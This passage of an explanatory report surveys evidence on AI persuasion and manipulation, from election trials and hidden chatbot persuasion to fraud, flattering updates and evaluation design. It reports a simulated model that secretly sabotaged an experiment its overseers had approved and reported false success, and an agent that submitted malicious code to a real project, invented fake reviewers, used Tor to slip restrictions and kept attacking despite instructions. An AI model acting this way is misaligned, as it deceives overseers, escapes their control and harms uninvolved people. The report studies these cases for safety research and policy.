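Studies differ widely on how long the effects last. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect on voters remained after more than a month. In an earlier study of people who believed a conspiracy theory, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the effect had barely faded after two months. Hackenburg and colleagues had the longest follow-up, in which 2,782 participants rated policy proposals again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations after four and a half months.

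The difference may arise because people keep hearing new arguments about policies and candidates, whereas someone who has changed their mind about the moon landing may not hear about it again for years. If so, timing matters a great deal in politics. A conversation ten months before an election would have an effect of about 2 points on polling day, and the same conversation the evening before could have an effect of 13.

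### Facts, speed and people who don't argue back

The slowed-down AI in the expert trials is the best clue to why AI persuades so well. The models made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed, and about 12 with the limits on length and speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, AI had no clear advantage over people. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well than the total number of claims.

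This evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers limited length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered. The relation across the 13 groups is only a correlation, so something else that goes with making many claims could explain it.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) looked for the cause by changing one feature of a conversation at a time. In the main experiment, 1,290 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why they believed it, and GPT-4 argued against the theory.

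| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
| Told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only removing the facts and arguments made a clear difference. Lin and colleagues had also found that AI was much less persuasive about the Canadian and Polish elections when it couldn't use facts.

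The result for brief replies may still be consistent with the idea that quantity matters. They contained half as many words and were no less effective, but the number of claims fell by only a third, from 26 to 18 per conversation. In the expert trials, going from 12 claims to 37 went with a gain of 4.2 points, or 2.6 points per doubling if each doubling adds the same amount. At that rate, dropping from 26 claims to 18 should reduce the effect by only about 1.5 points. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 to 7 points, so it would have missed this one. The two results are compatible if a persuader's first dozen claims matter more than the next dozen.

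Another explanation is that people resist an AI less than they resist a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought their partner was a person and others thought it was an AI. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to persuade something that couldn't be persuaded, and they changed their minds more.

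This can't easily explain the expert trials, where nobody told participants they were talking to an AI, although some may have guessed from its long, instant replies. It may also matter less on serious subjects. Costello, Pennycook and Rand cite a study in which AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about equally whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. Fast, long replies might still leave people too little time to think of objections. But changes of opinion made without much thought usually fade faster, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'.

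### Does AI need to model its listener?

A chatbot can supply many facts, or benefit from a listener's reluctance to argue, without knowing much about that listener. This fits the small gains from personalised messages. A model that judges individuals poorly could still be a dangerous persuader, so a developer can't treat failure on tests of this ability as proof that a model is safe.

Participants in *Just the Facts* had explained why they believed the theory, though, so the AI did know something about each person. In a second experiment, a single message that answered those reasons had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Adjusting to the listener during the conversation therefore added fairly little, but choosing facts that answer a person's own reasons may be important. Someone who doubts the moon landing because the flag seemed to wave needs to hear about the rod that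 held it out, and facts about rocket fuel might do nothing. Choosing the right fact requires some understanding of what the person believes, even if that comes directly from what they just wrote.

A trial could separate the two explanations by holding the amount of information constant. Every participant would first give reasons for a belief. Half would then get a message that answers their own reasons, and half would get one that answers the reasons people most often give for that belief. Both messages would have the same length, number of claims and delay before appearing. The tailored message should work better if understanding the individual matters, and equally well if only the quantity of information does. The researchers could also vary the number of claims, to compare its effect with that of tailoring. They could tell some participants that a person wrote the message, to test whether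 people object less to one from an AI.

Such a trial is feasible. If changes in belief have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a difference of 2 points with 80% probability takes about 1,600 people per group. Several existing trials have been larger.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In the trials so far, researchers paid people to have the persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered American voters to use it for tasks such as planning trips. After four weeks, they randomly chose some users and instructed the chatbot to argue against those users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into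 a conversation. The other users had an ordinary chatbot. Eight weeks later, some of the users with the ordinary chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments shifted answers by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, while the open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

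The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject come up, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But limited reach explains only part of why hidden persuasion was less effective than open conversation. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised the share of users who met the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the group's overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on users who met the argument, and the open conversation was still about five times as effective.

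The hidden arguments were also much shorter, typically 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Some of their effect had probably faded before the final survey. Among users who had given the chatbot a chance to raise the argument in the previous 24 hours, the effect of seeing it was about 0.14 standard deviations. These users had chosen their own topics, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

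A company could try to get a larger effect by having its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, but users might notice. Even with this restrained version, participants rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using or recommend it. They didn't use it less during the study, but Velez and colleagues were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week.

Hidden persuasion would probably achieve less on a more divisive issue than basic income. Few Americans have fixed opinions on basic income, and it fits into conversations about work and money. But the effect could be larger with a chatbot trained to persuade, or with people who don't know they might see persuasive material. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, and participants knew they were in a study in which they might see such material.

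### Why the effect is hard to find in the world

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, we should be able to see it working by now, and he finds no evidence that it is. In his view, AI can win an argument but can't make people listen. Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention.

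A simple formula shows why attention matters so much:

average shift = share of people reached × effect at the time × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose 2% of voters have a persuasive conversation with a chatbot in the weeks before an election, the conversation moves each of them by 10 points, and a third of the effect remains on polling day. The average voter moves by 0.02 × 10 × ⅓ ≈ 0.07 points. A chatbot twice as persuasive would raise this to only 0.13 points. Reaching everyone would raise it to 3.3 points, but most people show little interest in talking to a chatbot about politics. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in late September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections.

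The cost of reaching people also limits what campaigns can save. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, including the cost of getting that voter's attention, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saves a quarter to a half, but each vote is still expensive. Opponents can buy the same technology, and voters who hear from both sides may end up close to where they began. Political advertising faces the same conditions, and its effects are also small.

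Linch puts current AI's persuasiveness somewhere between that of an ordinary person and that of an ordinary professional persuader. This conflicts less with the expert trials than it seems, because Linch's definition of persuasion includes attracting attention, building relationships and shaping what whole groups believe. The trials test only what happens once someone has agreed to talk. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the trials, but also thinks the trials may underestimate what AI can do, because ethical rules stop researchers from testing it fully.

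One experiment that ignored those rules supports this. Researchers from Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. According to Linch, their accounts were more successful at changing minds than 98% of users. In an earlier OpenAI test, where people were paid to rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the same forum, the model reached only about the 78th percentile. The Zurich accounts lied about who they were, in one case claiming to be a trauma counsellor, so the result combines the effects of good arguments and deception. Although the experiment took place in the real world, the forum's users were already asking to be persuaded, so it doesn't refute the argument about attention.

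One of the three main replies to the sceptics is that we would probably miss a moderate effect. An election has no control group, and Velez and colleagues needed random assignment and 2,566 completed surveys to detect their small effect. A hidden campaign of the same strength could shift a close election without showing up in the polls. The lack of visible evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI is already changing opinion on a massive scale, but it does little to rule out a shift of one point.

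Another reply is that few organisations have tried to persuade people with AI. Hackenburg and colleagues began their expert trials only in October 2025, and they cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. Campaigns may need several elections to learn how to use it well. If slow adoption explains the missing effects, they should grow over the next few years as more campaigns use AI, whereas wide adoption that still moves few voters would suggest that the real limit is voters' attention.

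Current evidence is weakest for people who have talked to the same chatbot for months or years. Velez and colleagues gave their users four weeks to get used to the chatbot before the persuasion began, and average trust in it rose only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The hidden arguments had a larger effect on users who trusted the chatbot than on other users (0.060 versus 0.021 standard deviations), but the difference could be due to chance. Twelve weeks with a research chatbot is also poor evidence of what happens when someone has confided in a chatbot for a long time and come to rely on its advice.

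People who ask a chatbot for advice are already paying attention to it, and they are more likely to ask about personal decisions than about politics. On Velez and colleagues' platform, 4.5% of conversations concerned everyday money and work, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. A chatbot would therefore have far more chances to influence how its users spend their money than how they vote, but the largest trials have measured mostly political opinions.

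## Which threats the evidence supports

In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered its users, and withdrew it within days. This is the clearest real-world case of a chatbot misbehaving because its developer trained it on users' reactions, and it was an accident. Propagandists and fraudsters use language models too, but public reports mostly show them using the models to automate tasks and write text, which doesn't require predicting how anyone will react. In 2026 an AI agent invented people to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. This was the most alarming incident of the year, but it is weaker evidence of skill at modelling people than it first appears.

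### How to judge a threat

A criminal who uses a chatbot to write fluent Polish may do a lot of harm without predicting anything. To find out what prediction adds, we have to compare what someone achieves with it to what they could achieve without it:

harm added by prediction = harm with the forecast − harm with the next best method

An analyst can make this comparison by answering six questions:

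1. Who is the actor, and what do they want?
2. Which decision would a forecast improve?
3. How accurate does the forecast have to be to improve it?
4. What would the actor do without a forecast, and what would that cost in money, time and risk of exposure?
5. What would still stand in the way if the forecast were perfect?
6. What observation would change the verdict?

The evidence supports some claims about these threats better than others. A claim is "shown" if someone measured or recorded what it describes, "inferred" if it follows from such evidence plus an assumption, and "speculative" if it depends on something nobody has observed.

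### Testing propaganda in private

Suppose a party or a foreign government wants to publish the strongest of 20 draft messages. In the earlier example, a model with a correlation of 0.4 gained about 1.5 points at this task. Testing the messages on people could achieve the same. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, people's answers have one of 25 points and n people read each message, the average answers correlate with the true effects at

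r = 2 ÷ √(2² + 25²/n)

With 30 people per message (n = 30), the correlation is 0.4, so a survey of 600 people would rank the 20 messages as well as the model does. At $2 a person, the survey would cost $1,200, which a political party or a state could easily afford. Even matching a correlation of 0.85 would take only about 400 people per message, or $16,000.

The model's bigger advantage is secrecy. A campaign that tests messages on a social media platform has to run accounts or buy advertisements, which the platform can trace and outside researchers can archive. If the campaign runs an open-weight model on its own computer instead, investigators lose the chance to detect it during testing. However, most of the evidence for accurate forecasts comes from American survey experiments, so a state that wanted to influence voters in Moldova would have to test some messages on Moldovans before it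 knew whether to trust the model's forecasts.

In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts for its clients. Claude decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, based on the account's invented personality. It was predicting what a fictional person would do, which is a different task from predicting how readers would respond. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral.

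Documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, come closer to the feared case. Researchers at Vanderbilt University made the documents public in August 2025 and said they described a system for collecting data about people from social media and tailoring propaganda to them. The company had also compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied doing psychological profiling. If the documents are accurate, they show that someone wanted to predict people's reactions, but we don't know whether the predictions were any good.

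An operation can test messages on a language model privately and leave outsiders nothing to find, so the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that nobody does it. Leaked files showing predicted effects beside the messages an operation later published would settle whether it happens. Showing that the testing matters would also require evidence that the chosen messages did better than the ones staff would have picked without it. Even with perfect forecasts, a campaign would still have to get people's attention.

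### Fraud and recruitment

A forecast could help a fraudster decide whom to approach and with what story. It wouldn't have to be accurate, because someone who contacts thousands of people can afford to be wrong about nearly all of them. But this also means that a fraudster can do without it. A fraud makes money if

share of targets who pay > cost per target ÷ average amount taken from each victim

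Suppose victims lose $2,000 on average. If a human fraudster spends $20 worth of time on each target, the fraud breaks even when 1% of them pay. If a chatbot does the talking for 20 cents, it breaks even at 0.01%. The lower cost lets the fraudster profit from a group in which a hundredth as many people would pay, without predicting anything about them.

Fraudsters can also easily find credulous people by seeing who answers. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2012 that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, to put off everyone except the people most likely to pay.

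Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 describes two relevant cases. In one, a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users helped people run romance scams by providing convincing writing, and advertised Claude's emotional intelligence. In the other, a criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Claude analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, sometimes more than $500,000, and wrote ransom notes designed to frighten each victim. This involved some prediction, because Claude had to estimate what each victim would pay. But any experienced extortionist would look at the victim's accounts, and nothing suggests that Claude's estimates were better than the criminal's own would have been.

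The secret Reddit experiment by Zurich researchers is more informative about targeting, although it wasn't a fraud. For some replies, a language model first guessed the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. In the researchers' draft results, these replies were hardly more successful than the generic ones.

Prediction should be more useful to recruiters for whom a failed approach is dangerous. An intelligence officer who tries to recruit the wrong engineer risks exposure, and an extremist group that writes to 10,000 strangers will soon attract police attention. But these recruiters need to know which individuals will say yes, and language models are bad at predicting individuals, so this threat is speculative for now.

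A fraudster with perfect forecasts would still have to get the victim's money past the bank. The AI Security Institute has developed a way to measure how much text-based models help in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios. An evaluator could extend such a test by giving some participants a chatbot alone and others a chatbot plus predictions about each target. If the second group did much better, some of the current concern about automation should shift to prediction.

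### An assistant that holds or steers its users

A company that runs a popular chatbot can experiment on its users directly. Suppose it gives a new version to 100,000 users and leaves another 100,000 with the old one. If about half of them come back the next day, chance typically shifts the difference between the groups by 0.2 percentage points, so the company can reliably detect a change of about 0.6 points. It can then keep whichever version brings more people back, without knowing why that version works better.

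The company can also train the chatbot on users' ratings, which builds a prediction of their approval into the model. OpenAI did this in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. By the company's account, the additional use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery, though other changes in the update may have contributed too. The automated test results looked good, and users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

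Williams and colleagues had seen similar behavior with simulated users. The ChatGPT update makes their result more credible, because real people's ratings helped to produce the flattery and a routine release process failed to stop it. We can infer that other companies run this risk if they train on user approval. We can only speculate about whether any company has deliberately used such training to steer what its users buy or believe. A developer could do this with little change to the method, by rewarding purchases instead of ratings, but OpenAI was only trying to make its chatbot more pleasant.

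The main obstacle for a company is that users may notice. The flattery was so obvious that people posted examples within days. A chatbot that nudged people towards one brand of insurance would be harder to catch, because each user sees only their own conversations and has no control group to compare them with. To detect it, outsiders would need the company's records of its experiments. The verdict on deliberate steering would change if those records showed that managers released a version because it raised spending, after their own tests had found that it misled people.

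### An AI system that anticipates its supervisors

An AI agent whose plan conflicts with its instructions could refuse, ask for permission, or go ahead without telling anyone. Predicting how its supervisors would react could help it choose. Trial and error is risky for the agent because supervisors who catch it once may retrain it or take away its permissions, so prediction is more valuable to it than to a propagandist or a fraudster. Even a crude prediction may be enough, such as that people will undo any action they notice.

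A model has acted on a prediction of this kind in a simulation. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models to work in a fictional AI laboratory whose staff had overruled the models' objections to an experiment. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it cancelled the experiment, the staff would notice and probably restart it. Instead, it secretly made the experiment ineffective, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked direct questions.

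Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. Of the other 11 models, one did so once and the rest never did. These rates are weak evidence of how often models would interfere in ordinary use, because the researchers were looking for scenarios that produce such failures and had refined this one partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. Its prediction was also easy, because the fictional staff had already restricted its posting rights after it objected.

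### The fake accounts of July 2026

No recorded incident shows an AI system doing this to its real supervisors. The nearest is from July 2026, when the AI Security Institute was testing whether AI agents could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. In 122 runs, it found 19 actions that went beyond the test and affected the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

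In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It had wrongly concluded that infecting the project would get it into the simulated network (SC Media, *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, 2026). The agent researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities. When a student in Texas warned that the code was malicious, the agent edited it to look harmless and said the dangerous part was left over from private testing. A second fake account then defended the change, claiming to have reviewed it. The student began to doubt the warning but confirmed it by running the code in an isolated environment, and the maintainer rejected the change. UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

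Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". UK AISI attributes the conduct mainly to persistence at a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the behavior worse by making it appear to the agent that no permitted solution existed, but the agent also behaved this way in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

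Using a fake reviewer is manipulation, and it exploits people's tendency to trust a change more when someone independent vouches for it. The agent probably drew on some knowledge of this tendency when it chose the tactic, but it didn't have to understand this particular maintainer. In the attack on the XZ Utils software, which came to light in 2024, accounts that were probably fake also put pressure on a maintainer. Programmers discussed that attack at length online, so Mythos 5 could have copied the method. Nobody has published a forecast by the agent of what the maintainer it targeted would do, so we can't score its predictions. We know only that its tactics made a bystander hesitate and didn't convince the maintainer.

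The maintainer wasn't one of the agent's supervisors either. Its supervisors were the institute's staff, who discovered the attack when the agent set off an alarm by sending data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. An agent that was carefully anticipating its supervisors' reactions would probably have avoided setting off the alarm. The incident is therefore much better evidence that an AI agent will deceive a person who stands in its way than that it can predict how its supervisors will react. The same is true of an earlier incident that Lynch and colleagues mention, in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular charting library, after the maintainer rejected its code.

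### Was the agent modelling a person at all?

Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as a character staged for the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident with simulated internet responses. The model often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers collected 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real, which allowed the model to continue.

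The researchers then added clarifications to the summary of earlier work that the model used to resume its task. These stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

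A model's answers to questions about people are therefore an unreliable guide to how it will treat them. An evaluator who only asked Mythos 5 questions would have concluded that it understood the harm and would stop. Järviniemi and colleagues call its behaviour "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finished tasks, although their evidence for this is indirect.

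Such reasoning can defeat supervision even if the model doesn't predict what its supervisors will do. In Anthropic's own incidents, the company told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitoring system would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did in one of these incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. The model may have misled the monitor without trying to.

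The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often they would attack an uninvolved third party. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra's rate is harder to interpret because it usually wrote that the responses it was getting were fabricated. When Mythos 5 stopped short, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to get an email account, that a better understanding of the maintainer's mind wouldn't have removed.

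Newer Claude models attacked far less often (0.3% for Mythos 5.1), but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested on whether they behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may be better behaved, or they may behave well when they recognise what their evaluators are looking for. The second would be much closer to anticipating supervisors than anything Mythos 5 did to the maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell which explains the improvement.

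An experiment could test whether a model acts on predicted reactions by varying the supervisors. Half of the runs could include a record of supervisors who listen to objections, and half a record of supervisors who overrule them, with everything else the same. If the model objected openly to the first group and secretly worked around the second, its expectations about them would be guiding its behaviour. Evidence that a model did this with real staff, and predicted their reactions correctly, would move the threat out of the speculative column below.

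| | Shown | Inferred | Speculative | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign or state testing messages in private | Models rank messages better than chance, and operators use AI to run fake accounts | Simulation hides the testing stage and saves the cost of a small survey | Covert campaigns already choose messages this way | Getting people's attention |
| Fraud and recruitment | Criminals use chatbots to write to victims and set ransom demands | Cheap conversation helps fraudsters more than prediction does | Models can identify who will agree to be recruited | Collecting the money, and poor forecasts about individuals |
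| Company tuning an assistant | Training on users' ratings contributed to a flattering ChatGPT update | Other companies that train on approval run the same risk | A company deliberately steers users' spending or beliefs | Users who notice and complain |
| AI system anticipating its supervisors | A model hid its actions from simulated staff, and another used fake accounts against a real maintainer | A crude prediction can be enough for a model to choose secrecy | Models predict real supervisors well enough to evade them | Limited permissions, monitoring and practical barriers |

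## What developers, evaluators and governments can do

Most chatbot safeguards are meant to stop a model from writing harmful text, but GPT-4 could still rank existing anti-vaccination posts by how much they would discourage vaccination. Ashokkumar and colleagues told OpenAI and Anthropic about this gap and proposed that developers stop their models from simulating socially harmful experiments, with exemptions for legitimate research. Bickley also suggests protections against using AI to rank, optimise or target harmful messages.

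### Restricting harmful simulations

Such a restriction could also hinder research. Ashokkumar and colleagues surveyed 460 social scientists about how they would probably use these forecasts and what risks they saw. The team also used its archives to assess the forecasts for pilot testing, choosing interventions, and finding published effects that need replicating. The calculation that identifies the best vaccination message can also identify the most damaging anti-vaccination post if the sign is reversed. Blocking it would remove most of the forecasts' scientific value, so the restriction would have to depend on the subject or on who is asking.

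Restricting requests by subject would block content moderators and health researchers, who need to know which anti-vaccination posts do the most damage. Restricting them by intent means guessing who is behind each request. Suppose a model gets 10,000 requests a month to rank posts about vaccines, and 100 of them come from propagandists. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would block 90 requests from propagandists and 495 from other people.

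An exemption scheme would have to restore access for those 495 people. A developer could do this by checking users once, through their university or employer. That would work for large institutions, but a small charity or a local newspaper might find it too much trouble. Researchers would also need a version of the model that stays the same. Bickley points out that companies can change or retire their models without notice, which makes findings hard to repeat. Tightening a restriction halfway through a study would have the same effect.

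Prominent open-weight models also predict experiments well, so a state or a well-organised campaign could switch to one if Claude refused its requests. Refusing could also make matters worse. Anthropic was able to report on the operator of 100 fake political accounts because the operator was using Claude. If Claude had refused at the start, the operator might have moved to a model running on its own computers, where no developer could see what it was doing. For serious operations, letting the requests through while watching and investigating the account may be more useful than refusing.

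Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to consider whether similar models with few safeguards are already available when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. If they are, releasing its own model would add little risk. If every developer reasoned this way, none would restrict its models. But Google also notes that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant organisations adopt them.

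Narrow restrictions still seem worthwhile. Developers can have models refuse when a user states a harmful aim, and can look more closely at accounts that already show signs of running an influence operation. These measures would stop careless and casual misuse with little disruption to researchers. A general filter on simulated experiments would block many more legitimate users than propagandists, and the most capable propagandists would get around it.

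### Testing manipulation on people

The most direct way to test whether a model can manipulate people is to let it try on volunteers. Google DeepMind did this in nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India, described in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026). The researchers measured participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to use no AI, a model explicitly told to manipulate them, or a model that steered them without that instruction. Afterwards they measured attitudes again, recorded a decision by each participant and debriefed everyone.

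*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports studies in public policy, finance and health. Participants completed tasks such as making choices in simulated investment scenarios or saying which dietary supplements they preferred. The researchers attached real stakes to some decisions so that they could measure behaviour as well as opinion. For each model, they report efficacy, which is how far it changes what people believe or do, and propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative tactics. The models used these tactics most when told to. Developers need both measures because a model that manipulates unprompted puts every user at risk, whereas the main risk from one that manipulates only on request is deliberate misuse.

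The models were least effective on health, and success in one domain didn't predict success in another, so a developer can't clear a model for medical advice by testing it on investments. This makes thorough testing expensive. Detecting a 2-point difference between a new model and its predecessor takes about 1,600 people per group. Testing both models on three subjects in three countries would require 28,800 people and cost $144,000 at $5 each. A leading developer can afford that, but may not want to wait for the results. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) cites more frequent model improvements as a reason for building automated evaluations that can keep up.

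Ethics also limits what human trials can test. King writes that Google DeepMind is still exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be easier to influence. No responsible researcher would let a model try to manipulate someone in a mental health crisis, so the trials leave out some of the people who most need protection.

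### Testing manipulation on simulated targets

With simulated targets, a developer can run thousands of conversations overnight without hurting anyone. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* says simulation is of interest partly because it allows experiments that would be impractical or unethical with real users.

Results from simulated people are hard to check. To trust a simulated person in crisis, an evaluator would need to know how real people in crisis respond to manipulation, but nobody should run the trial that would show this. Simulated targets are therefore hardest to validate where developers have the best reason to use them. Even ordinary simulated listeners can badly mislead an evaluator. One rated a repeated slogan as more convincing than arguments from leading models.

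A developer could test several models on both people and simulated targets and check whether the two sets of scores agree. A reliable check needs many models. If five models' scores correlate at 0.8, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.99, which is too wide to show whether the simulated test is useful. With 20 models, the interval narrows to between 0.55 and 0.92. No single developer releases 20 leading models in a year, so companies would have to pool their results. Google DeepMind has made this easier by publishing the materials needed to repeat its human studies.

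Simulated targets are better suited to measuring how often a model lies, flatters or applies pressure (its propensity) than how well it persuades (its efficacy). Measuring efficacy well still requires people. To measure propensity, an evaluator needs a target realistic enough to provoke the model's usual behaviour, but the target's beliefs don't need to change as a person's would. However, a model may recognise that the target is simulated and behave better than it would with a real person.

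### A separate test of forecasting

Google DeepMind bases its manipulation tests of models such as Gemini 3 Pro on these human studies, which measure what happens when a person talks to a model. They don't measure whether the model can predict how people will respond to something they read elsewhere. A model can have one ability without the other. A chatbot may persuade people by supplying many facts quickly but be unable to tell which of 20 leaflets works best, while a model that is poor at conversation might rank the leaflets very well.

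To test a model's forecasting, evaluators would first run one large experiment on people's responses to new messages and keep the results secret. All the messages on a topic should argue for the same side, as in a megastudy. The model would rank the messages, and the evaluators would compare its ranking with the measured effects. They should also test other ways of ranking the messages, such as a panel of experts, an older model and a simple count of the factual claims in each message. If the count did as well as the new model, the model would not improve a campaign's ability to choose persuasive messages.

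Suppose evaluators want to reliably detect an improvement from 0.4 to 0.6 in the correlation between a model's forecasts and the true effects. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points and readers' answers have one of 25 points, this takes about 180 messages with 400 readers each. At $2 a reader, the test again costs $144,000. But a manipulation trial needs new participants for every model, while the forecasting test could score every later model on the same results until those results leaked. Most of the messages could be ordinary appeals about health or policy. To cover harmful messages, evaluators could add posts whose effects researchers have already measured, as long as the results were not in the model's training data.

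In a second stage, evaluators could measure what the forecasts add in practice by asking campaign professionals to choose the strongest messages and giving a random half of the professionals access to the model. The difference between the groups would be a direct estimate of how much more influence the model gives experienced professionals. The evaluators could repeat this with amateurs, who probably have more to gain.

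A low score would be only mildly reassuring, because a model might recognise the test and deliberately do badly (sandbagging), or someone might later find a better way to prompt it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, treats the result of a single capability test as a lower bound for reasons like these.

A high score alone wouldn't justify holding back a model, because a campaign could get equally good forecasts from an affordable survey. The score would be more useful for deciding how closely to monitor requests to rank political and health messages, and how much care to take before releasing a model's weights.

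### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI assessed persuasion risk before releasing models until April 2025, by which time its recent models had reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The updated Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for the most severe risks, tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI now addresses persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

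OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI says persuasion doesn't meet these criteria. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split over the new framework, and that some critics objected to the removal of persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI. The old framework's highest threshold for persuasion was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. No result in current trials comes close to that, but if a model ever reached that threshold, most people would want its developer to have been checking for it.

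Private forecasting meets only some of the criteria. The ability is measurable, since Ashokkumar and colleagues measured it, and someone could plausibly misuse it. But a small survey can do the same job, so its effects are hardly new, and changes of opinion are usually neither instantaneous nor irreversible. On the present evidence, OpenAI can reasonably leave forecasting out of its most severe category. It has less reason to skip measuring the ability altogether, because without measurements it won't know when that judgement stops being right.

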